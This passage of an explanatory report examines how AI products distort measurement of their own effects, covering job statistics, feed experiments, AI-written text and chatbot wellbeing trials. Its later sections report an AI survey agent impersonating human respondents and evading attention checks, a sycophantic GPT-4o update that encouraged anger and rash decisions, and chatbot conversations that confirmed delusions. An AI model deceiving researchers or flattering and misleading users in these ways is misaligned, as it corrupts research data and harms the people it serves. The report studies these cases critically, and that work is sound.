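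Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed and value, because a researcher may save a day by using AI to make an elaborate chart that nobody needs. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about value, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

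These figures are far higher than any estimate from the trials, and METR doubts them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident both had overstated their gains. The median respondent also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different people and one measures value while the other measures speed.

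METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may do different work, or they may judge their own gains more accurately because they know how wrong the programmers in the first trial were. Knowing this may also have led them to lower their estimates too much. In either of the last two cases, METR's publication of one study changed the answers to the next.

### How developers turn conversations into job statistics

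AI developers have usage records that don't depend on finding volunteers. Anthropic uses its records for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) produced its main measures by asking Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts.

The Index matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic counts each conversation towards the occupation that typically performs the task, so a conversation about fixing a program counts towards programming. Claude also classifies each conversation as work, personal use or coursework, and rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decided for itself. A conversation counts as "automated" if the user hands over the task with little further input, and as "augmentative" if the user and Claude work through it together.

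OpenAI's researchers took a similar approach in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), but they classified individual messages instead of whole conversations.

These methods classify tasks, which can differ from the user's job. In a survey that Anthropic (2026) published with the June edition of its Index, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of Claude sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for things other than managing. If more managers began writing software with Claude, the Index would show more programming, and a reader might wrongly conclude that programmers were using AI more.

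### How the numbers can move while jobs stay the same

A new product can change how people use AI without changing what they produce. For the June edition, Anthropic compared its coding tool, Claude Code, with two more general products: ordinary chat and Cowork, which handles longer office tasks. The average autonomy score was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same tasks. Among sessions that used Sonnet models, the gap was still 0.26 points. So if a fifth of chat users moved to Claude Code and kept making the same things, the average autonomy score would rise by about 0.05 points. The increase in delegation would be real, but people's jobs might not have changed.

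Results also depend on what a study counts. The median blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. An index of conversations would count each post once, but an index of user messages would count a typical post written in chat or Cowork 13 times as much as one written in Claude Code, so blog writing would appear to collapse as writers moved to Claude Code.

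Price changes can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer's chatbot has 200 conversations, half for work and half personal. A student discount then adds 100 conversations about coursework. The share of work conversations falls from 50% to 33%, although workers use the chatbot as much as before. Anthropic reports that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid work than its early users did, so some of the change in its figures reflects who has joined.

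New models complicate comparisons over time. Anthropic took the sample for its January edition in November 2025, just before it released Claude Opus 4.5. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from 5 to 12 February, when it was releasing Opus 4.6. A comparison between the two editions therefore spans two model releases, and the second sample may include people who were only trying out the latest model. A new default model could change the figures even more, because it also reaches people who never change their settings.

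The classifier can cause instrument drift. Suppose 40% of conversations are truly automated, and the classifier correctly labels 80% of these but mislabels 10% of the others as automated. The published figure will be 38%. If a better model correctly labels 95% of the automated conversations and still mislabels 10% of the others, the figure rises to 44%. A developer could detect this by running the old and new classifiers on the same transcripts and publishing both results.

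In June, Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling, added a classifier for the output of each conversation, and changed how it breaks down the results by product. Continuous sampling is an improvement because a single week can be a poor guide to a whole season. Tax questions, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. But after these changes, readers can't safely treat the old and new figures as one series.

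Drift in a developer's index can also affect independent research. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used Anthropic's figures to identify the occupations in which people use AI to automate work. With the first edition of the Index, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 9.8 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automation. The figure was 8.4 points with later editions, which also cover use by businesses through their own software, so the changes in the Index made little difference to the main result.

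### Why a gap between occupations isn't a count of lost jobs

Most studies of AI and employment compare occupations whose tasks AI can do easily, such as customer service, with less exposed ones, such as cleaning. The usual method is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The result measures the effect of AI on exposed occupations only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI and AI had no effect on the less exposed group.

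Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

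AI can also affect employment in the comparison group, a problem called interference. The 19% gap therefore doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs in these occupations that AI has eliminated, though people can easily misread it that way. If AI leads companies to hire fewer junior programmers, some graduates will take less exposed jobs instead. Spending on AI may also create construction jobs, and cheaper services may raise demand for other kinds of work. All of these would increase employment in the comparison group and widen the gap.

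The authors' figures allow a rough calculation. Of every 100 young workers in their data in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 in the others. By June 2026, there were about 51 and 47, or 98 in total. The number of jobs that AI added or removed depends on what would have happened without it. The table assumes that both groups would then have changed by the same percentage:

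| Change in both groups without AI | Total jobs without AI | Total jobs observed | Effect of AI on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 110 | 98 | 12 fewer jobs |
| 2% fall | 98 | 98 | No change, but about 5 jobs move to less exposed occupations |
| 11% fall | 89 | 98 | 9 more jobs |

The 19% gap is the same in every row. The last row is hard to believe, because employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10% over the same period. But AI may have helped older workers partly at the expense of younger ones, so we can't tell from the growth in older workers' employment what would have happened to younger workers without AI.

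The gap may also have causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and point out several problems. Employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, then began to fall before ChatGPT appeared. By November 2022 it had returned to about its pre-pandemic relative level, and it kept falling, which is some evidence against a simple return to normal. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 18 points, and adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved it to 9. That adjustment may remove the effect of some unrelated shock to educated workers, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in college.

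The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 in a large Census Bureau survey, with an interval that included zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services. The paper warns that changes to the survey's weights may explain some of the difference elsewhere, but it also advises against applying the ADP figures to the whole economy.

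### Similar questions in France, Canada and the United States

In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, a post for the French central bank, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and companies that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other companies. Comparing companies can't show AI's total effect on jobs either, because successful companies may be more likely to adopt AI, and adopters may take business from companies that don't use it.

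In the press, Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reported the hiring result as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The headline of Rahmoune's *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* (2026) said that AI had "destroyed" them. A comparison between occupations can't support that claim unless AI left hiring in less exposed occupations unchanged. A contract that a company never offered is also different from a lost job, especially when fewer employees are leaving.

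Statistics Canada measured hiring directly and found almost the reverse pattern. According to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 in jobs with low exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs where AI could more easily replace workers, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. A simple difference-in-differences gives −0.2 − (−0.7) = +0.5 percentage points, which, taken at face value, would mean that AI had increased youth hiring in the more exposed jobs.

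Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said that US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth had also affected the Canadian labour market. If one of these reduced hiring most in jobs less exposed to AI, it could hide a negative effect of AI. The result also depends on the starting date. Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9% over the study's comparison period, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021. A study that started then would find a far larger fall, much of which might be a return to normal after a hiring boom.

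The Canadian and American results don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different countries and age groups, and the ADP data overrepresent large companies. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap came mainly from reduced hiring, so the lack of a gap in the Canadian hiring data is striking.

The Budget Lab at Yale found no economy-wide disruption that it could link to AI. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI became widespread. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes a later analysis with similar conclusions.

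Comparing today's labour market with earlier periods avoids the need for an unaffected group of occupations, but it assumes that the past is a good guide to what would have happened without AI. The occupational mix also can't show job losses that are spread evenly across occupations. If every occupation shrank by 5%, the mix would stay the same, so researchers also need to look at total employment and unemployment. Even then, total employment can remain stable while employment in a small group falls. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

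### Do forecasts of job losses change hiring?

A forecast of job losses can affect employment before AI does. A company that expects AI to do junior employees' work next year may stop hiring them this year. Students may avoid a profession that they expect to shrink. AI developers make some of the most prominent forecasts. In 2025, the chief executive of Anthropic warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

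Comparisons between occupations can't easily separate the effects of AI from the effects of forecasts about AI, because forecasters and researchers tend to single out the same occupations. *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, tries to separate the two by tracking companies' adoption of AI as well as occupations' exposure to it. If hiring in exposed occupations fell at companies that had not yet adopted AI, expectations about AI would be one possible explanation.

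Some evidence suggests that employers and workers expect job losses. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French companies surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. In Anthropic's survey of Claude users, more than a third of respondents thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. But neither result shows that anyone hired fewer people because of a forecast.

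The evidence on students' choices is weaker still. If many young people were avoiding exposed occupations, employers would have fewer applicants and might have to offer higher starting pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between exposure and starting pay for young workers. For a time, however, pay grew somewhat faster among young software developers than among older ones, and the researchers mention a smaller supply of workers as one possible reason. It may also be too early for employment data to show much, since a student who chose a different four-year degree in autumn 2023 because of ChatGPT would normally graduate in 2027.

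Layoff announcements are a poor measure of AI's effects, because companies choose which reason to give. Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports that US technology companies announced 81,747 layoffs in the first quarter of 2026 and that nearly half cited AI, though some analysts think AI has become a convenient excuse. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) likewise says that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for other reasons. If widespread predictions of job losses make that excuse more believable, the number of layoffs blamed on AI could rise without any increase in layoffs.

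The employment data partly support this suspicion. In the ADP records, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the decline was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had increased departures. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

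Overall, this is thin evidence either way on whether forecasts change what employers and students do. Researchers could test this more directly by showing a prominent job forecast to a random half of a large group of hiring managers, then comparing how many junior employees each half hired over the following year.

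## How do product changes distort studies of news, search and online opinion?

A company can change the feed or search page researchers are using as their comparison, and a correct result can go out of date within months. AI systems also add machine-written text to the archives and survey panels researchers use to study opinion. The best-documented case is an experiment on Facebook during which the company changed its ranking algorithm.

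### The Facebook feed experiment of 2020

Facebook normally uses an algorithm to choose and order the posts that each user sees. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested what happened when users saw the newest posts first instead. The team included academics and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook.

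*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes how the experiment worked. In August 2020, invitations appeared at the top of users' Facebook and Instagram feeds. The researchers asked consenting adults in the United States to answer five surveys and share data on their activity on the platform. They then randomly assigned participants either to keep the usual algorithmic feed, as a control group, or to switch to a chronological one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, covering the presidential election on 3 November and the dispute over the result. About 23,000 of the participants were Facebook users.

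People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, although on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. The share of untrustworthy content on Facebook was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, which is equivalent to the statement in some accounts that the chronological feed raised it by more than two thirds (1/0.591 ≈ 1.69). But after three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

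Readers could easily take this as a finding about Facebook's algorithm in general. The political scientist Kevin Munger has warned for years that research on social media goes out of date. Yet even he, in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, concluded from the experiment that the algorithm "actively results in less political content and less zero-credibility clickbait".

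### Sixty-three emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims about voter fraud. Axios' *Facebook confirms new steps to curb election misinformation* (2020) reported two days after the election that the company had confirmed some of them, such as demoting posts with election misinformation and limiting the spread of some livestreams. But the paper on the experiment didn't mention the changes, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing or effect of most of them.

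In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimated the combined effect of these changes from a separate Meta dataset that records how often users saw links to news articles. They used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check to classify more than a thousand news sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. This period includes 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the control group probably spent more than half the study with an unusually strict feed.

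If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was 59.1, a gap of 40.9%. Suppose the emergency changes cut the algorithmic share by 24% on those 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the algorithmic share would have been about 68 and the gap 32%. If the changes had applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been 22%. On these assumptions, the emergency changes explain roughly a fifth to a half of the gap, and the ordinary algorithm still showed people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did.

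Bagchi and colleagues concede several limits. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more reports against them, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to badly rated news sites. (They got similar results using NewsGuard, another ratings service.) The period of the drop doesn't exactly match the dates of the experiment. False claims may also have surged after the election, in which case the emergency changes had a larger effect than the measured 24%.

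The changes may also have affected the chronological feed. David Lazer, who co-authored the original experiment, told Northeastern University's news service that Facebook temporarily reduced the visibility of pages that shared misinformation, which discouraged them from posting it. If those pages posted less misinformation, both groups had less of it to see, and the calculation above overstates the correction. Lazer said that Facebook "pulled many switches" and that nobody can tell which mattered, but he thought the measures had dramatic effects. Later work from the same collaboration supports this. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, researchers found that exposure to misinformation generally fell when Facebook's moderation was most intense.

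Guess and colleagues published a reply. Its main point, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, was that they had compared the chronological feed only with the algorithm Facebook was running during the study. They stood by their conclusions and pointed out that the original paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. Their defence is correct, but a reader would have taken the warning to mean some other system that Facebook might have used, not a change it had already made during the study. Meta said that it had told the researchers about the measures, while the project's independent observer said that the team had not discussed them widely.

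It is less clear how the emergency changes affected the results on political attitudes. They probably widened the difference in untrustworthy content between the two groups, which made the experiment more likely to detect any effect of that content on attitudes. It detected none. But the changes may also have made the algorithmic feed less divisive. If the ordinary algorithm polarises people and the emergency version doesn't, comparing the emergency version with a chronological feed would miss the harm.

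### What random assignment could and couldn't do

Random assignment made the two groups alike, on average, in everything except their feeds. The differences between them were therefore real effects of having one feed and not the other. The trouble is that "Facebook's algorithm" meant one product in September and another in November. If A(t) is the algorithm in use on day t, the experiment estimated the average over 91 days of

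outcome with the chronological feed on day t − outcome with A(t) on day t

This comparison is valid for the feed as it was on those days, but it can't show what would have happened under an algorithm that Facebook wasn't running, such as the one it went back to in March 2021. Comparing the groups week by week would help, because a gap that suddenly widened in early November would point to the emergency changes. However, the news also changed that week and could have widened the gap.

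Researchers can reduce the problem by controlling how participants' feeds differ. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. Without the platform's cooperation, they re-ranked the feeds, moving posts up or down if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. This changed how participants felt about their political opponents. X could still have changed its algorithm during the study, but the change would have reached every group, and the researchers would still have known what differences they had introduced between the groups' feeds.

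Researchers can go further and write all the feeds themselves, as in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), so that no company can secretly change the control condition. The plan was to recruit 1,600 people to Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and randomly assign each person one of three feeds: the newest posts first, the posts likely to get the most engagement, or a mixture of political views with fewer toxic posts and fewer posts from the most prolific users. Referees saw two main drawbacks in the plan. Participants would open new, anonymous accounts without their friends and family, so their experience would be unlike ordinary social media. And with about 530 people in each group, the experiment could detect effects on attitudes of about 0.10 standard deviations or more, whereas one of the larger effects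 in earlier research was 0.03 to 0.06.

*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) predicts that such studies will become easier as researchers share tools. But all these designs compare individual users, so they miss any effect on the people who write the posts. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may produce more of them, and users with a chronological feed will see those too, which is another case of interference. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this point about the Facebook experiment. That paper's own experiment found that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. The Facebook experiment found no such difference, but it measured general attitudes over months instead of reactions to single posts. Neither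 study could measure how algorithms had changed what people write.

### Do findings expire?

Even a perfectly controlled experiment produces findings about the past. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that online products change so fast that findings about them may lose their value before researchers can accumulate enough of them to be useful. He calls a finding's ability to hold at a later date its temporal validity.

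His argument starts from the standard way of applying an experiment's result to a new place. Let x stand for a type of person or situation, and τ(x) for the effect on that type. The predicted effect in the new place is

Σ τ(x) × (share of type x in the new place)

Suppose an experiment finds that a new feed increases daily time on an app by 4 minutes for young users and 1 minute for older users. In a town where half the users are young, the predicted average increase is 2.5 minutes. This method works only if the feed is the same in both places, users of the same type respond alike in both, and the experiment included every type of user in the town.

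Munger argues that the last condition fails over time because new types appear. If a third of users later start reading the feed through an AI assistant, the experiment provides no value of τ for them, however many people took part. His own example is research on how governments censored the media before the mid-2000s. It included no cases in which most people had a smartphone with a camera, so it was a poor guide to the Arab Spring uprisings.

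Researchers usually check whether a result still holds by repeating the study. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the Meta experiments, because the company is unlikely to agree again and the products no longer exist in the same form. Instagram's feed became much more algorithmic in the summer of 2021, after the experiment but before its publication. Munger wants researchers to do more descriptive work, such as regularly measuring what people see online, because it costs less to keep up to date than experiments do.

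Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think this is too pessimistic. Every causal estimate, even one from a randomised trial, depends on assumptions, so they don't see needing assumptions about the future as a special defect. They also argue that researchers can learn how something works from a result even after the exact number is out of date. Many changes happen because people and companies adapt to incentives, and researchers can study how they adapt.

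### Testing the argument on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test, using an experiment on X three years after the Facebook study. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned participants to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. X already let users choose between the two feeds, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. Some participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so it could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

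| | Started on the chronological feed (about 1,200 people) | Started on the algorithmic feed (about 3,760 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch tested** | Algorithm on | Algorithm off |
| **Engagement with X** | Up 0.14 standard deviations | Down 0.06, not statistically significant |
| **Views on policy and current news** | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative | No significant change |
| **Partisanship and hostility to the other party** | No significant change | No significant change |

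Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect on X in 2023, just as on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. The result held in a different year, on a different platform with a different owner, so findings about feeds don't always go out of date quickly. But the other half of the X experiment shows that the earlier result was easy to misread. Many people had taken it as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect political views, when the Facebook experiment had only tested taking the algorithm away from people who were used to it.

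Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, which may explain the difference. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it recommended, so a chronological feed doesn't give them the feed they would have had without the algorithm. The experiment that asked ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks has the same limitation.

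The contrast isn't conclusive. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for these measured differences barely changed the results, but the two groups may also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as how much control they want over what they see. The political effects seemed to come from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues also acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their study without telling them, so what happened on Facebook could have happened in their study too.

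Both sides of the debate are partly right. The 40.9% gap in untrustworthy content depended on the settings of one product in one autumn, and it was out of date before the paper appeared. The null result for switching off lasted longer, and the mechanism behind it may last longer still, because it depends on people continuing to follow the same accounts and not on the details of any algorithm. But a regulator can't use the mechanism to work out how much untrustworthy news Facebook is showing people this month, and has to measure it again.

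The experiment that rearranged Google's search results ended in January 2024. In May of that year, Google began showing AI-written summaries above its ordinary results in the United States. People probably still prefer results near the top, but a summary that answers the question gives them less reason to click on any of them, so a result that is moved down may now lose a different share of its clicks.

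### When AI writes the text that researchers study

A feed algorithm changes which posts people see. Generative AI also changes who or what wrote them. This can change the outcome itself when a study is about how scientists write, or cause instrument drift when a study uses their writing to measure something else, such as how confident they are in their results.

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimates how common AI-assisted writing has become in medical research. The researchers searched more than 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024 for words that had become much more common than earlier trends would predict. The use of certain style words, such as "delves", rose abruptly after chatbots appeared. The researchers concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of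 abstracts in 2024, and on up to 40% in some groups of papers.

To see why this is a minimum, suppose that 20% of abstracts would have contained at least one of the telltale words without AI, and that 33.5% did. If nothing else made the words more popular, AI must have put them into at least 13.5% of abstracts. The true share is higher if AI also worked on abstracts that contain none of these words, or on some that would have contained one anyway. The method can't distinguish an abstract that a chatbot wrote from one whose grammar it corrected, but it doesn't need a detector that judges individual texts, which would make its own mistakes.

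Certain words become a less reliable sign of AI writing once people know about them. Geng and Trotta, in "Human-LLM Coevolution" (2025), found that "delve" became less common in the abstracts of new research papers soon after researchers publicly identified it as a sign of AI in early 2024. Other words that chatbots favour, such as "significant", kept spreading. Authors may have started removing the well-known words, or newer models may use them less. A researcher who kept counting "delve" would therefore conclude that AI use was falling when it might be rising. Researchers could also overestimate AI use if people pick up vocabulary from AI-written text and use it in their own writing.

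The software library wordfreq estimated how often people use words in dozens of languages, partly from web pages. Its creator, Robyn Speer, announced in 2024 that she would stop updating it because text from generative AI had polluted the data. The last version covers language up to 2021, so it remains a good record of how people wrote before chatbots, but researchers can't use it to study how their language has changed since.

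### When people stop writing in public

AI can also reduce how much people post online. Many programmers who once posted questions on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, now ask a chatbot in private. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, in "Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms" (2024), compared activity on Stack Overflow with that on similar sites they expected ChatGPT to affect less: Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites.

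In this case AI changed the outcome itself, because people posted less. The researchers regard 25% as a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China found ways to use ChatGPT and may therefore have posted less on the comparison sites. The comparison has other weaknesses. For example, the war in Ukraine disrupted Russian programmers' lives in the same year, though that would not explain why the Chinese sites and mathematics forums gave similar results.

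The fall also makes Stack Overflow less reliable for measuring other trends. Suppose a researcher uses the number of questions about a programming language to estimate how many people are learning it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found larger falls for the most widely used languages, so a popular language could seem to be losing learners faster than an obscure one even if the number of people learning each stayed the same.

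### When AI answers the survey

Online surveys depend on the assumption that a person is answering. Survey companies try to catch careless people and simple bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. For "The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research" (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that takes surveys by itself. The agent kept up an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers and wrote at a level that suited its supposed education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

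This shows what an agent can do, not how many survey responses already come from one. But a small share is enough to cause trouble. If c is the share of responses that come from agents, a poll measures

(1 − c) × average human answer + c × average agent answer

Suppose 50% of people support a policy, and AI agents always say they do. If agents submit none of the responses in the first wave of a survey and 5% in the second, measured support rises from 50% to 52.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. An analyst comparing the two waves would mistake this instrument drift for a shift in public opinion.

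Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of AI agents answering surveys, because the agents end up in every group. Agents that ignore the treatment make its effect look smaller. The agent Westwood tested could also guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it, which would make an effect look larger or create a false one. In a study of AI's effects, the bias could be especially hard to spot, because people who let an agent answer for them are likely to be among the heaviest users of AI.

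### What a clean baseline would need

*From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026) lists three reasons why a finding about online life may change: people behave differently, the platform structures their interactions differently, or researchers can see a different part of the system. It recommends recording the system's version and the conditions of access along with the results. A public register of product changes would make that easier. But researchers studying AI-written text and survey answers also need to compare them with something the product can't affect.

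Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can provide a baseline for writing. It should come from an archive that saved it at the time, since a website can put an old date on a new page. The archive should also cover several years, because vocabulary changes for reasons other than AI. Kobak and colleagues' data run back to 2010, so they could compare the rise in words that AI tends to use with the smaller effect of the COVID pandemic on how scientists wrote. The archive remains a valid record of earlier writing, but trends projected from it become a less reliable guide each year to how scientists would have written without chatbots.

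Survey researchers can recruit people by post or in person and check their identity offline. This keeps out invented respondents, but a real person can still ask an AI agent to fill in the form. To find out how often this happens, a survey company could randomly assign members of a verified panel to answer the same questions either in a supervised room or at home. People also give more socially acceptable answers when someone is watching, so a difference between the groups would not measure AI use directly. But if the difference grew from year to year while the procedure stayed the same, AI use would be a likely cause.

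A region with limited access to the product can serve as a comparison, as Russia and China did in research on Stack Overflow. The region needs to have followed a similar trend to places with full access before the release, and researchers need to know how many people there get round the restrictions. Such regions may not stay useful for long. Chinese companies have since released capable chatbots of their own, so users of a Chinese programming site can no longer serve as a comparison group without AI.

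## How can a developer study its product's effect on users' minds while it keeps changing the product?

A developer can give randomly chosen people different versions of its product over the same weeks and compare how they feel. This works even when the world around them is changing. Effects that take years to build up are much harder to measure, because no version lasts that long and users' expectations change along with the product. Much of the evidence on both problems comes from OpenAI, which ran a large trial of ChatGPT and, the following spring, released an update that it had to withdraw within days.

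### What the ChatGPT trial randomised

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran their 28-day trial in autumn 2024, alongside an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to the chatbot before. For the analysis, the company ran its classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, and 4,076 users answered a pop-up survey. OpenAI also supplied the accounts for the trial. Its staff led the report on the whole project and MIT researchers led the paper on the trial, but each paper has authors from both institutions.

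The trial randomly assigned participants to nine groups that differed in mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging one) and topic (personal, practical or not set). Participants chose how long to chat beyond the daily minimum, so the trial can show the effects of mode and topic but not of time spent.

The revised abstract of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports no significant effect of mode or topic on loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations or more, so smaller effects are still possible. Dropout is another concern, since only 981 of the 2,539 people who joined finished. But each of the nine groups ended with at least 99 people, and the average was 109, which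 suggests that no version drove away far more people than the others.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Readers are most likely to remember this finding, but the randomisation doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation. They also found that people who socialised less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more. The correlation could arise because heavy use isolates people, because isolated people use the chatbot more, or both.

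Phang and colleagues' earlier summary of the trial was more favourable to voice. They reported that, after adjusting for time spent, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But people choose how long to chat after researchers assign them a mode, so adjusting for time can undo the randomisation. Suppose an engaging voice gets sociable people to chat for half an hour a day, while only very lonely people chat that long by text. Among half-hour users, the voice group would look less lonely even if voice had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Something like this could have happened in the trial, because the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

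The trial was more successful at exposing a selection effect in OpenAI's records. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional classifiers between three and ten times as often as text conversations. When the researchers assigned the mode at random, they found no clear evidence that voice conversations were more emotional. They concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice. A developer with only usage records could easily have concluded that the voice feature caused the difference.

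Some of the classifiers score the chatbot's messages rather than the user's. If an update made ChatGPT more affectionate, these classifiers would register more emotional use even if users typed the same messages as before.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic and encouraged people's anger and rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had reviewed before the release. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. People seemed to like the update, judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had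 no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update.

The A/B test probably measured correctly whether people liked the new version, but it didn't measure whether the new version was good for them. OpenAI had also added thumbs ratings to the update's training signals, so it was using the same kind of rating to shape the model and to approve it.

Ratings from Claude users show why that is risky. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the AI might confirm a delusion or dictate private messages word for word. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having followed the AI's advice against their own values, often with regret. But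 it was above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

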